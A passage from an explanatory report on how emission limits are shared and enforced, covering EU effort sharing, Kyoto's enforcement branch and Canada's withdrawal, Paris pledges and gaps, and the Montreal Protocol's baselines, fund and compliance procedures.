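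Take a state with an allocation of 100 units this year and 96 next year, which emits 105 this year. It has three main ways to deal with the excess of 5:

- It can borrow 5 units from next year, which is within its limit of 7.2. Next year it may then emit 91.
- It can buy 5 units from another state and keep its full 96 for next year.
- It can do nothing. The Commission then adds 5 × 1.08 = 5.4 units to next year's emissions, so the state may emit only 90.6.

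Borrowing carries no penalty, while doing nothing adds a penalty of 0.4 units. If the state does nothing and then emits 101 units the following year, its emissions count as 106.4 against an allocation of 96. The new excess is 10.4, and 11.2 units carry over to the year after.

The multiplier works like 8% annual interest on an unpaid debt. A government that plans to buy allocations eventually gains from waiting a year only if it expects their price to fall by more than 7.4%, since it will then need 1.08 units for every unit it could have bought now. The interest also compounds, because the check covers five years at once. A state that exceeded its limit by 5 units in 2021, left the excess uncovered and then met its limit exactly every year would carry 7.3 units into 2026.

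The ban on transfers is a weaker sanction than it looks, because a state that is short of allocation rarely has any to sell. It does stop a government from selling part of its allocation early and then emitting more than the remainder allows.

Neither step costs a state money directly. The Commission could bring infringement proceedings, which can end in fines, but its spokesperson Anna-Kaisa Itkonen called them neither the first step nor a priority, according to the Cypriot news article *Διπλή εκκρεμότητα για την Κύπρο στο κλίμα* (Philenews). The regulation also sets no allocation for 2031 from which a state could repay an excess in 2030. A successor could carry over the deduction, as the present regulation does with deductions that states incurred under the law for 2013 to 2020.

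### The record up to the 2026 assessment

Every member state complied in every year from 2013 to 2020, although some did so only by buying allocations from other states. Malta repeatedly exceeded its limits and bought from Bulgaria. Germany exceeded its limit in 2020 and bought from Bulgaria, Czechia and Hungary. This compliance record is weak evidence that binding limits change behaviour, because the EU as a whole cut the covered emissions by about 16% against a target of 10%, the pandemic reduced emissions in the final year, and surplus allocations were plentiful.

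The limits have been harder to meet in the present period. In 2024, emissions from the effort-sharing sectors were about 20% below their 2005 level but exceeded the sum of the national limits for the first time, by 1.6%. They barely changed in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026). The Commission now projects that existing and planned policies will cut emissions by about 38.5% by 2030, short of the 40% target.

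The 1.5-point gap is much smaller than the gap of more than six points in the states' draft plans. But the projection depends on governments carrying out every measure they have planned. The EU took 20 years to cut these emissions by 20%. To reach even 38.5%, it must now cut another 18.5 points in five years, close to four times the earlier pace.

In its 2025 report, the European Commission found ten states on course to exceed their limits in at least one year, even after saving and borrowing. Cyprus, Croatia, Italy and Romania would do so by 2025, and Austria, Estonia, Germany, Ireland, Malta and Sweden between 2026 and 2030. The other 17 would build up enough surplus to cover these shortfalls and still have 125 to 175 million tonnes left over the decade. Because the ten could buy the surplus they needed, the Commission declined to conclude that any state was making insufficient progress.

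The EU can miss its 2030 target and still have allocations left over, because the target concerns one year while states can carry unused allocations across the decade. The legal test is therefore closer to a ten-year budget than to a target for 2030. For example, if a state has limits of 100, 90 and 80 over three years and emits 92, 89 and 86, it exceeds its final limit by 6. But it has saved 9 units by then, so it complies with 3 to spare.

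A year later the Commission drew the opposite conclusion from very similar figures. It put the surplus at about 140 million tonnes, within the earlier range and still enough to cover every deficit, but no state had reported a transfer. On 9 November 2026 it therefore announced it would ask nine states for corrective action plans, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus not on course to meet 2030 climate targets* (2026). Romania and Estonia had left the list, and Lithuania had joined it.

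| Projected to exceed their limits | States |
|---|---|
| In 2021–2025 only | Croatia |
| In both periods | Cyprus, Italy |
| In 2026–2030 only | Austria, Germany, Ireland, Lithuania, Malta, Sweden |

Austria's Green party said in a press release that the Commission had demanded such plans for the first time (Grüne, 2026). It also said all nine states were already over their budgets, which is wrong for Austria. Austria has to cut its emissions by 48% and is projected to exceed its budget in the years from 2026.

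None of the nine has formally broken the law yet. The first compliance check, in 2027, covers 2021 to 2025, and the second, in 2032, covers 2026 to 2030. States can still report transfers until the first check begins, so late purchases could bring Croatia, Cyprus and Italy into compliance. The second date matters more because a state that overshoots in 2026 may wait six years for a formal finding, and by then the government responsible will probably have left office. The annual assessments and corrective action plans are meant to cover the years between checks, but the Commission had not used the plans until 2026.

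Higher emissions from Germany could prove the projections wrong. In 2026, official figures showed Germany just meeting its national emissions budget for 2021 to 2030. According to RECYCLING magazin's *Emissionsbudget bis 2030 gefährdet* (2026), the government's independent expert council believes those figures understate emissions up to 2030 by 60 to 100 million tonnes. Part of the difference would come from power generation, which the ETS covers, so not all of it would count toward an effort-sharing deficit. But even half of the difference would use up a good part of a surplus of 140 million tonnes.

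### National limits after 2030

The annual limits end in 2030, and without a new law the EU would have no binding national targets for transport, buildings, farming or waste. The Commission has started work on a successor to fit the EU's 2040 target of a 90% cut in net emissions from 1990 levels. That target became law in April 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU greenhouse gas emissions fell in 2025, but nine countries lagged behind*, 2026).

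According to *Evropská komise zveřejnila výzvu pro vnitrostátní klimatické cíle po roce 2030*, a Czech trade report from Průmyslová ekologie, the Commission wants post-2030 national climate targets to cost less and to allow more flexibility between sectors, and it will examine a role for international carbon credits. It also wants to keep other sectors from having to make up for a shortfall in the carbon that forests absorb. The Commission was still developing the framework as of its November 2026 progress report.

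The Commission's plans for the ETS will affect how much the national limits must reduce emissions. In July 2026 the Commission proposed to lower the ETS cap more slowly, by about 3.7% a year from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036, compared with 4.3% now. If the 2040 target stays fixed, every extra tonne that industry is allowed to emit must be cut elsewhere. Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026) reports that some governments resist a weaker ETS partly because it would force faster cuts in farming and forestry, where they face the fiercest opposition at home.

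### Do transfers discipline laggards?

The case for transfers under effort sharing rests on each state owning its surplus. A state that exceeds its emission limit must persuade another state to part with some of its surplus, whereas a state that falls behind on the renewables target can rely on other states' surplus for free. A finance ministry that expects a bill has a reason to ask the transport ministry what it is doing about cars. Emission cuts also have the same effect on the climate wherever they are made, so it is sensible to let a country with expensive options pay for cheaper cuts elsewhere.

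All of this assumes that the bill for buying other states' surplus is large enough to notice. The price depends on how much surplus those states hold, and in the period to 2020 they held far more than anyone needed. Some of it came more from generous limits than from effort. Bulgaria, for example, was allowed to increase its emissions by 20% and could sell what it did not use. The European Commission again lists Bulgaria, along with Greece and Portugal, among the states furthest ahead of their 2030 targets, and Bulgaria's required cut is the smallest in the EU. If a seller would have been under its limit anyway, the buyer has paid for no additional reduction.

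Timing matters just as much. In June 2024 the campaign group Transport & Environment (2024) urged the countries furthest behind to start negotiating at once, so that new policies could begin in time both at home and in the countries selling to them. A deal struck in 2024 could have paid for heat pumps in Greece, but one struck in 2027 for the years up to 2025 can only move units between accounts, because the emissions have already happened. Transfers for the first period will therefore mostly let countries that exceeded their limits comply without further cuts.

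For 2026 to 2030 they could still do better, partly because the surplus is less secure than it appears. It depends on planned measures that governments may not carry out. The EU is also heading for a shortfall of 40 to 55 million tonnes against its 2030 target for carbon absorbed by land, and states can use effort-sharing allocations to cover their share. No state has to sell, and a cautious government may keep its surplus in case its own emissions rise. If Germany buys late, the price may be high or the supply too small.

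The Commission's change of position in 2026 helps here. It used to count purchases that states might make someday, so a state behind on its target could point to other countries' surplus without spending anything. Now a state that relies on buying has to show a deal or submit a plan for cutting its emissions at home. The plan can still be poor, and the Commission's opinion on it is not binding.

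## Assigned limits under Kyoto and self-set pledges under Paris

When the EU divides a target among its members, it can rely on a common court and a common budget. Governments have twice tried to limit greenhouse gas emissions globally without either. Kyoto gave industrialised countries fixed limits with a penalty for exceeding them, while Paris lets nearly every country write its own pledge. Both treaties let a country leave on a year's notice, as Canada did with Kyoto and the United States did with Paris.

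### The numbers in Annex B

In 1995 governments agreed that only industrialised countries would take on limits, which spared them the hardest part of the division. Over the next two years, delegations proposed formulas for setting those limits based on population, wealth and energy use, but the conference adopted none of them. The EU asked for a uniform 15% cut from 1990 levels and settled for 8%. The United States had offered only to return to 1990 levels, but accepted a 7% cut after securing the right to trade emission units. Annex B of the protocol lists the resulting limits without explaining how they were chosen.

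Negotiators also had to decide which emissions the percentages would cover and what baseline to measure them against. One conference draft from the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, covered carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide and left industrial gases such as hydrofluorocarbons to a later meeting. The final treaty covers all of them. Former communist countries could choose a baseline from before 1990, when their factories were running at full output. Australia won a clause letting it add emissions from land clearing to its 1990 baseline. It had cleared much less land since then, so its limit was easier to meet than it appeared.

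Each percentage determined a country's assigned amount, the total it could emit over the five years from 2008 to 2012. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year and had a limit of 94% could emit 94 × 5 = 470 million tonnes. At the end of the period, each country needed one unit for every tonne it had emitted. Countries could buy spare units from one another or earn credits by paying for cuts elsewhere. The *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (Centre for International Law, 1997) also lets countries meet their limits "individually or jointly", which the EU used to redivide its limit among its members.

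The treaty could take effect only after industrialised countries responsible for 55% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. When the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the others could not reach that figure without Russia, and negotiators nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for its forests.

| Country | Limit for 2008–2012 (% of base year) | What happened | Limit for 2013–2020 (%) |
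|---|---|---|---|
| EU (15 members) | 92 | Met jointly | 80 |
| United States | 93 | Never ratified | None |
| Canada | 94 | Left in 2012 | None |
| Japan | 94 | Emitted more and bought units | None |
| Russia | 100 | Emitted far less | None |
| Ukraine | 100 | Emitted far less | 76 |
| Norway | 101 | Emitted more and bought units | 84 |
| Australia | 108 | Met | 99.5 |

The last column comes from the Doha Amendment of 2012, which the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013) sets out in full. By 2012, Japan and Russia no longer wanted an assigned limit.

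### The enforcement branch

The compliance procedures in UNFCCC (2005) created a committee with two branches. The facilitative branch advised countries in difficulty. The enforcement branch, with ten members, ruled on whether a country had broken its obligations. Its rulings needed a three-quarters majority that included most members from industrialised countries and most from developing countries, so neither group alone could find a country in breach.

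Experts reviewed each country's emissions every year and referred problems to the committee. After the final review, countries had another 100 days to buy any units they lacked. If a country was still short, the enforcement branch had to apply three consequences:

- It deducted 1.3 times the excess from the country's assigned amount for the next period.
- It required an action plan within three months, with the causes of the excess, the measures the country would take and a timetable.
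- It suspended the country's right to sell units.

If the country with 470 million tonnes emits 500 million, it is 30 million over and loses 39 million from the next period. An assigned amount that would have been 450 million becomes 411 million. Multiplying the excess by 1.3 after five years is equivalent to adding about 5.4% a year, which is milder than the 8% that the EU adds under effort sharing.

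A country could appeal to the full conference of the parties, but only on the ground that the branch had denied it due process. Climate Action Network (2021), an alliance of environmental groups, explains that overturning a decision took a three-quarters majority, and that developing countries had asked for the right to appeal because they wanted political oversight of the branch. Article 18 of the protocol posed a more serious problem, because it allows binding consequences only through an amendment. Governments instead adopted the procedures by an ordinary decision, so lawyers could dispute whether the 1.3 penalty was legally binding.

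In practice, the branch was most useful in enforcing reporting requirements. A country could trade only if it kept a reliable inventory of emissions and a working register of units. In 2008 the branch considered cases against Greece and Canada (UNFCCC, 2008). It suspended Greece from trading because of weaknesses in its inventory system, then restored its rights about seven months later, after Greece had fixed them. It dropped the case against Canada, which had set up its register in the meantime. Suspension worked here because Greece lost its trading rights immediately and could regain them within months.

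### A penalty that Canada could leave behind

Canada had promised to emit 6% less than in 1990. By 2011 it was emitting about 700 million tonnes a year against a limit of about 560 million. At that rate, it would exceed its limit by roughly 700 million tonnes over five years. Kyoto's penalty multiplier of 1.3 would have raised the amount it had to make up to about 910 million tonnes, more than a year of its emissions.

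In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that meeting the target would have meant sending about C$14 billion abroad. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first commitment period ended and about three years before the enforcement branch could have ruled that Canada had exceeded its limit. Article 27 of the protocol allows any party to withdraw.

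A country in Canada's position could buy the missing units immediately, repay them later at 1.3 to 1, or leave. A higher multiplier makes repaying later less attractive than buying now, but it doesn't make staying more attractive than leaving. Raising it from 1.3 to 2 would have given Canada a bigger reason to leave. A penalty can deter a country only until leaving becomes the better option, and under Kyoto a government that left lost some reputation and little else.

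Even a country that stayed in the protocol could avoid the deduction, because it came out of the country's next assigned amount and no country had to accept one. A country facing a deduction could ask for a larger amount to make up for it, or refuse one altogether, as Japan, Russia and New Zealand did. The Doha Amendment took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered, so for eight years there was no second limit in force from which to deduct anything.

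### Full compliance and surplus allowances

All the countries that remained bound by their Kyoto limits complied. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, compared final emissions with final holdings of units for the 36 countries that took part fully. Only nine emitted more than their limits: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was about 1% of the emissions that the protocol capped, and each country covered its share with units from elsewhere.

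This record is less impressive given how much room the limits left. As a group, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than they were allowed to. Shishlov and colleagues attribute about 2.2 billion of that to "hot air", the surplus units of countries such as Russia and Ukraine. Those countries' emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy before the treaty was negotiated, yet their limits let them return to 1990 levels.

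Without the surplus, the group would still have complied, with 0.2 billion tonnes a year to spare. Including the United States and Canada at their actual emissions would have used up about 1 billion tonnes of the margin. Neither change alone would have put the group over its limit, as the study points out, but together they would have left it about 0.8 billion tonnes a year short. The group's success therefore depended on generous limits for some members and the absence of two large emitters, and the 2008 financial crisis also helped.

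This makes full compliance weak evidence that the penalty worked. Governments tend to accept limits they expect to meet, and the one that had the most trouble meeting its limit withdrew before compliance was assessed. Still, Japan, Spain and the other seven paid for units when they could have refused, which is hard to explain unless they gave some weight to a legal limit. Negotiators also learned from the surplus. The Doha Amendment cancels the part of a country's new assigned amount that exceeds its average emissions in 2008 to 2010, so a generous limit could no longer produce units to sell.

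### What Paris makes binding

The Paris Agreement legally requires each country to submit a pledge (a nationally determined contribution, or NDC), report on it and renew it, but not to meet the target in it. On the last day of the Paris conference, the United States had "shall" changed to "should" in the sentence asking developed countries for economy-wide emission targets, because a binding target would probably have needed US Senate approval.

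From the second round on, countries must at least explain their pledges clearly enough for others to understand, according to UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025). Each pledge should also go further than the country's last one. But countries choose their own baselines and may pledge in different units, such as total tonnes or emissions per unit of GDP, so comparing two pledges often requires a model and many assumptions.

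The rest of the cycle is reporting and discussion. The counts below, except for the stocktake, come from UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a draft decision that governments discussed at the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya.

| Step | How often | What others may do | State of play, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Every five years | Read it and ask for more | 167 parties have filed new ones |
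| Transparency report | Every two years | Read it | 140 first reports |
| Technical review | After each report | Check it against the reporting rules | 112 reviews |
| Questions from other countries | After the review | Ask about progress, in public | 80 parties involved |
| Global stocktake | Every five years | Assess all countries as a group | One completed, the next due in 2028 |

A country's transparency report contains an emissions inventory and tracks progress against indicators that the country chose. Expert reviewers can point out that the inventory omits a source or that an indicator lacks data, but they are not allowed to judge whether the pledge is adequate. The compliance committee is not allowed to examine a pledge's content either, and it must work in a non-punitive way. Its only powers are to talk to a country that has filed nothing, help it find money and expertise, recommend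 an action plan, and state publicly that the country has not filed.

Countries have been slow to meet even their binding duties. Pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025, but only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced targets by the end of September, Health Policy Watch reported. Fourteen months later, most of the others had filed. The first transparency reports were due at the end of 2024, and by October 2026 the 137 parties that had reported accounted for about 85% of global emissions, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026). Some of the missing reports don't breach the agreement, because the poorest countries and small island states may report at their own discretion. Late filers seem to face embarrassment and to file eventually, which is more than most of them ever did under Kyoto.

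### Two gaps that are hard to measure

Countries' current pledges fall far short of the emissions cuts needed to limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C. The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026) reports that, by the UN's latest count, these pledges would cut global emissions by 6% from 2019 levels by 2035, or by 9% if countries also meet pledges that depend on help from abroad or other conditions. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a cut of about 60%, and staying below 2°C about 37%.

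The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) measures from 2025 and gets somewhat different figures. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) puts the pledged cut at 11 to 15% by 2035, against the 45% that UNEP considers necessary. The UNEP text in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) puts the 2035 gap at 16 billion tonnes if countries also fulfil their conditional pledges. The gap would have been 25 billion tonnes under the scenario UNEP used a year earlier, which assumed that deep cuts had started in 2020. Because they hadn't, UNEP switched to a scenario that starts from 2025 and lets warming peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C before it falls back. This change of scenario alone reduced the gap by 9 billion tonnes.

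UNEP's measure of the delivery gap has a similar problem. UNEP now projects about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries fully deliver their pledges. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gave 2.8°C and 2.3 to 2.5°C. The gap narrowed with little improvement in governments' policies. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) explains that UNEP stopped counting the pledge of the United States, which left the agreement in January 2026, and now uses a projection of the country's current policies instead.

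In the example of three countries with a shared target of 100 units, Country C promised 15 units and built 13. If C withdraws its promise but still builds 13, and the analysts enter 13 in its place, the delivery gap falls from 8 to 6 and the ambition gap rises from 10 to 12, even though the group has still built 82 units. Anyone tracking a scheme that members can leave therefore needs to look at both gaps together.

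The remaining countries' record on their pledges is poor but uneven. In 2025, most were not on course to meet even their 2030 pledges, according to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming* (2025). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, finds that progress has essentially stalled for five years, with better and worse policies cancelling each other out. It also projects 2.6°C of warming if countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as a year earlier despite a round of new pledges.

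### The United States' withdrawal

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, in 2020 and 2026. Its reversal of climate policies has added almost 0.9 billion tonnes to projected US emissions in 2030, according to UNEP's text in Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution* (2026). The report's lead author, Anne Olhoff, expects this to add about 0.1°C to warming by the end of the century. Most of that harm comes from the policy changes, which a government could have made without leaving the agreement.

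Canada left Kyoto, under which it faced a large bill, but the United States left Paris even though that agreement has no penalty for missing a pledge. Negotiators had weakened the Paris text partly to keep the United States in, and the concession didn't secure lasting membership. It did make it easy for a later US government to rejoin in 2021 by a simple notice, which a treaty with a binding limit might not have allowed.

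No other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement so far. Under Kyoto, by contrast, several governments cited the absence of large emitters as a reason to refuse a second limit. A country that chose its own pledge has less to gain by leaving and less reason to feel exploited when another country leaves.

### The duty behind a pledge

In its 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that countries do not have complete discretion over their pledges under the Paris Agreement. Each pledge must reflect the highest ambition the country can manage, and the pledges together must be able to achieve the temperature goal. The court also applied a stringent standard of care to the efforts countries must make, and this standard is stricter for countries with greater means and a larger share of past emissions.

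Current pledges together plainly fall short of the goal, so on this reading at least some countries have pledged too little. The court offered no allocation key to identify them. A country accused of pledging too little can answer that its own share is fair and that others should do more. To settle the dispute, a judge would have to pick a key, and governments have failed to agree on one since 1995.

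The opinion also applies to countries outside the treaties. According to the court, customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, requires every state to prevent significant harm to the climate. Leaving the Paris Agreement does not end that duty, and states outside the agreement have a harder time showing that they have met it. A state that breaches the duty may have to stop the conduct and, if another state can prove that the conduct caused it harm, pay compensation. But an advisory opinion is not binding by itself, and the court can hear a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s.

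### Depth of duty against breadth of membership

A shared limit can achieve about the same total cut through large cuts by a few countries or small cuts by many. If countries with 25% of world emissions cut theirs by 20%, the total falls by 5%. If countries with 80% of emissions cut theirs by 6%, it falls by 4.8%. The first arrangement needs strong obligations and leaves most emitters without limits, while the second needs nearly every country to take part and can impose only small cuts.

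Defenders of Kyoto can argue that assigned limits worked wherever countries tried them. Each government with a limit knew exactly how many tonnes it could emit, and nine governments that exceeded theirs paid to cover the excess. On this view, Kyoto failed because too few countries took part, and nobody has shown that softer rules produce larger cuts. They can add that voters and courts can tell when a country has exceeded an assigned limit, whereas a country can miss a Paris pledge after years of "best efforts" without anyone being able to say whether it broke its word.

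Defenders of Paris can answer that participation was the whole problem. China, India and most other growing economies would not accept assigned limits, and without them even perfect compliance could not have stopped global emissions from rising. Paris got pledges and regular emission reports from nearly all of them. Making this case in a 2025 letter, Simon Stiell, the UN climate chief, projected that emissions would fall by about 12% from 2019 levels by 2035, compared with a rise of 20 to 48% expected before Paris. The projected fall has since halved to 6%, partly because the United States has left and partly because actual pledges have replaced modelled ones, but that is still much better than a rise of at least 20%.

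That comparison overstates the effect of Paris, though. The "before" range comes from three scenarios with little or no climate policy, and solar power became cheap much faster than anyone expected, which would have cut emissions with or without a treaty. Countries' pledges may have sped up the fall in solar prices by giving investors some confidence. UNEP finds that many climate policies have reduced emissions, but nobody can say how many of them Paris influenced.

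Broad participation makes joint decisions harder to reach, because nearly 200 governments must agree on each one. Stiell (2026) acknowledged in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* that they couldn't adopt the main political text at the Antalya conference. A smaller group could have moved faster and checked its members more strictly.

Paris was probably the better treaty for the 2010s, since the realistic alternative was a second Kyoto period with few large emitters in it. But its defenders expected the review cycle to raise ambition over time, and the latest round provides little evidence of that. The review cycle relies on governments being embarrassed by a collective shortfall for which none of them is individually to blame. Kyoto's penalties also had a weakness, because governments could avoid them by leaving the treaty. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone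 restricted trade with countries that did not join, but neither Kyoto nor Paris penalized countries for staying out.

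## Shared production cuts under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol has both binding limits and nearly universal membership, a combination that neither Kyoto nor Paris achieved. It aims to protect the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation in the upper atmosphere. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, drift up to that layer and destroy ozone. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the treaty in 1987, according to *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013). It now has 198 parties, which have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

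### Baselines and percentage cuts

Under the Montreal Protocol, each country has a baseline, usually its own use in certain years, and every country in the same group makes the same percentage cuts from it. The worldwide ceiling is the sum of the national limits, as the protocol sets no separate total in tonnes. Allocation therefore depends on past share, but this matters less than it did under Kyoto because most of the schedules end at zero. Under those schedules, the baseline affects only how much each country may use before the phase-out is complete.

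*Article 3* of the Montreal Protocol, published by the UN's Ozone Secretariat, defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Governments can get these figures from factories and customs offices, without measuring leaks from millions of refrigerators. Each substance also has a weight based on the harm it does to ozone. CFC-11, once common in foam, has a weight of 1, and methyl bromide, a pesticide, has a weight of 0.6.

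The schedule for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs and deplete less ozone, shows how this works for a developing country. Suppose a country made 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, exported 4,000 tonnes of it, and imported 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-141b in each baseline year, 2009 and 2010. The weights are 0.055 for HCFC-22 and 0.11 for HCFC-141b, so its production was 550 weighted tonnes and its consumption was 550 + 110 − 220 = 440 weighted tonnes.

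| Period | Share of baseline allowed | Consumption limit | Production limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 100% | 440 | 550 |
| 2015–2019 | 90% | 396 | 495 |
| 2020–2024 | 65% | 286 | 357.5 |
| 2025–2029 | 32.5% | 143 | 178.8 |
| From 2030 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

For ten years after 2030, the country may still consume an average of 11 weighted tonnes a year, or 2.5% of its baseline, mainly to service old cooling and fire-fighting equipment. The weights also influence what it cuts first, because giving up 400 tonnes of HCFC-141b frees as much of its limit as giving up 800 tonnes of HCFC-22.

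Under the Montreal Protocol, one country may transfer production allowances to another if their combined output stays within their combined limit (treaty text held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). A company can then close an underused plant in one country and supply both countries from a plant in the other.

The 1987 text would only have halved CFC use in developed countries by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1 January 1996, according to Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. They could tighten the target this quickly because a decision to speed up cuts in an already listed substance binds every party without the kind of ratification that delayed Kyoto's second set of limits.

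### More time and money for developing countries

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987 but expected to need refrigerators. *Article 5* in the Ozone Secretariat's text gives them ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting substances per person. Developed countries had to end CFC use by the end of 1995 and developing countries by 2010, according to SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures*.

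The delay came with a cap of 0.3 kilograms per person a year, so a country of 50 million people could not exceed 15,000 weighted tonnes, however fast its economy grew. Its baseline for CFCs was its average consumption in 1995 to 1997 or the 0.3-kilogram level, whichever was lower. Governments knew the rules well before 1995, so a country using 4,000 tonnes had some reason to let its consumption rise before the count began, though the cap limited how much it could gain by doing so.

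A delay alone would have left poorer countries paying to solve a problem that richer ones had mostly caused. In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, to which developed countries contribute. It pays the added cost of compliance, such as what a factory owner must spend on a new production line to make refrigerators without CFCs. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. Down To Earth's *The road ahead* calls the fund pivotal in persuading developing countries to ratify.

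The fund had allocated $570 million, or roughly $7 a kilogram, to projects meant to eliminate about 84,000 weighted tonnes, but by the end of 1996 they had eliminated only 20,487 tonnes. The committee still approves projects one by one. Recent examples in Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects* include ammonia freezing for Morocco's fishing industry and a switch to less harmful foam in Ecuador.

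Developing countries insisted that the treaty link their duties to financial support. Under the treaty, their ability to comply "will depend upon" finance and technology from developed countries. A developing country that has taken every practicable step and still cannot comply because support was inadequate may notify the Secretariat. The parties must then consider the matter, and nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against that country in the meantime.

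This clause could matter more in the coming years. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, according to a later allAfrica report. That is 41% to 57% of the estimate and well below the record $965 million for the previous three years. The carry-over suggests that a lack of money was not the only thing holding projects back. Even so, a government that misses a limit in 2029 will be able to cite the funding shortfall.

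### The Kigali groups

Manufacturers replaced CFCs and HCFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete ozone but can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs too, though not to zero. Full implementation could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol went into the final talks with four rival proposals, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016) sets side by side. The resulting amendment divides developing countries into two groups. The second group consists of ten countries, including India, Pakistan and several Gulf states, that wanted more time because of their hot climates and growing demand for cooling.

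| | Most developed countries | Developing, Group 1 | Developing, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline years for HFCs | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Added to the baseline | 15% of HCFC baseline | 65% of HCFC baseline | 65% of HCFC baseline |
| Freeze | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut of 10% | 2019 | 2029 | 2032 |
| Final cut | 85% from 2036 | 80% from 2045 | 85% from 2047 |

The addition to the baseline gives countries room to replace the HCFCs they are giving up, and it can be very generous. Kigali's limits are based on the gases' warming effect, measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Suppose a Group 1 country used 8 million tonnes of HFCs a year in 2020 to 2022 and has an HCFC baseline of 10 million. Its HFC baseline is 8 + 6.5 (65% of 10) = 14.5 million tonnes, so the 2024 freeze still lets its consumption grow by 81%. Its limit falls to 13.1 million in 2029 and 10.2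 million in 2035. The limit doesn't drop below the country's 2020 to 2022 consumption until 2040, when it falls to 7.3 million.

Because so much depends on a few years of data, governments have a reason to revisit the figures. In 2025 Armenia asked to revise its HFC figures for 2020 to 2022, but the committee that handles compliance found the country's evidence insufficient, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*.

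### Reporting and non-compliance

Every country reports its production, imports and exports each year. It must also license imports and exports, so the Secretariat can compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports.

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), a possible breach can reach the ten-country Implementation Committee in three ways. Another party can submit a complaint with evidence, the Secretariat can raise a problem it finds in the data, or a country can report itself. A country facing a complaint normally has three months to reply. The committee tries to find out what went wrong, though it can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. It then recommends a response to the full meeting of the parties, which makes the decision.

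Self-reporting often serves a country's interest because the country can ask for more time and help before anyone accuses it of hiding something. The parties usually then adopt a formal decision containing an action plan with a date for each reduction. As long as the country keeps to the plan, the others treat it as a member in good standing and it remains eligible for assistance. If it falls behind, they can caution it and then suspend some of its treaty privileges, including those concerning trade and funding. In practice, other countries may stop supplying it with the substance it has overused.

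Russia was the hardest early case. It counted as a developed country, so it had to end CFC production by January 1996, but its economy had collapsed and its factories were still making CFCs. In 1995 it told the other parties that it would miss the deadline. That December, they supported international funding for Russia, tied to better reporting. Over Russia's objections, they also allowed it to export CFCs only to some of its former Soviet neighbours.

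Russia could not draw on the Multilateral Fund, which serves developing countries. The Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, instead paid much of the cost of converting Russian industry. A 1998 decision set dates for Russia to end production and use. Donor governments then paid, through the World Bank, to close seven plants, and production stopped in December 2000.

Russia was almost five years late and received money rather than a fine. A bankrupt producer could hardly have made up a deduction like Kyoto's. The softer approach got the factories closed, but other governments also learned from it that a missed deadline need not bring a heavy penalty. In the meantime, the export limits kept the harm from spreading. In 1997 the parties added *Article 4A*, in the Ozone Secretariat's text, which requires a country that cannot stop production on time to ban exports of used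 and recycled stocks as well. Without that ban, its factories could sell new gas abroad labelled as recycled.

### Trade with countries outside the treaty

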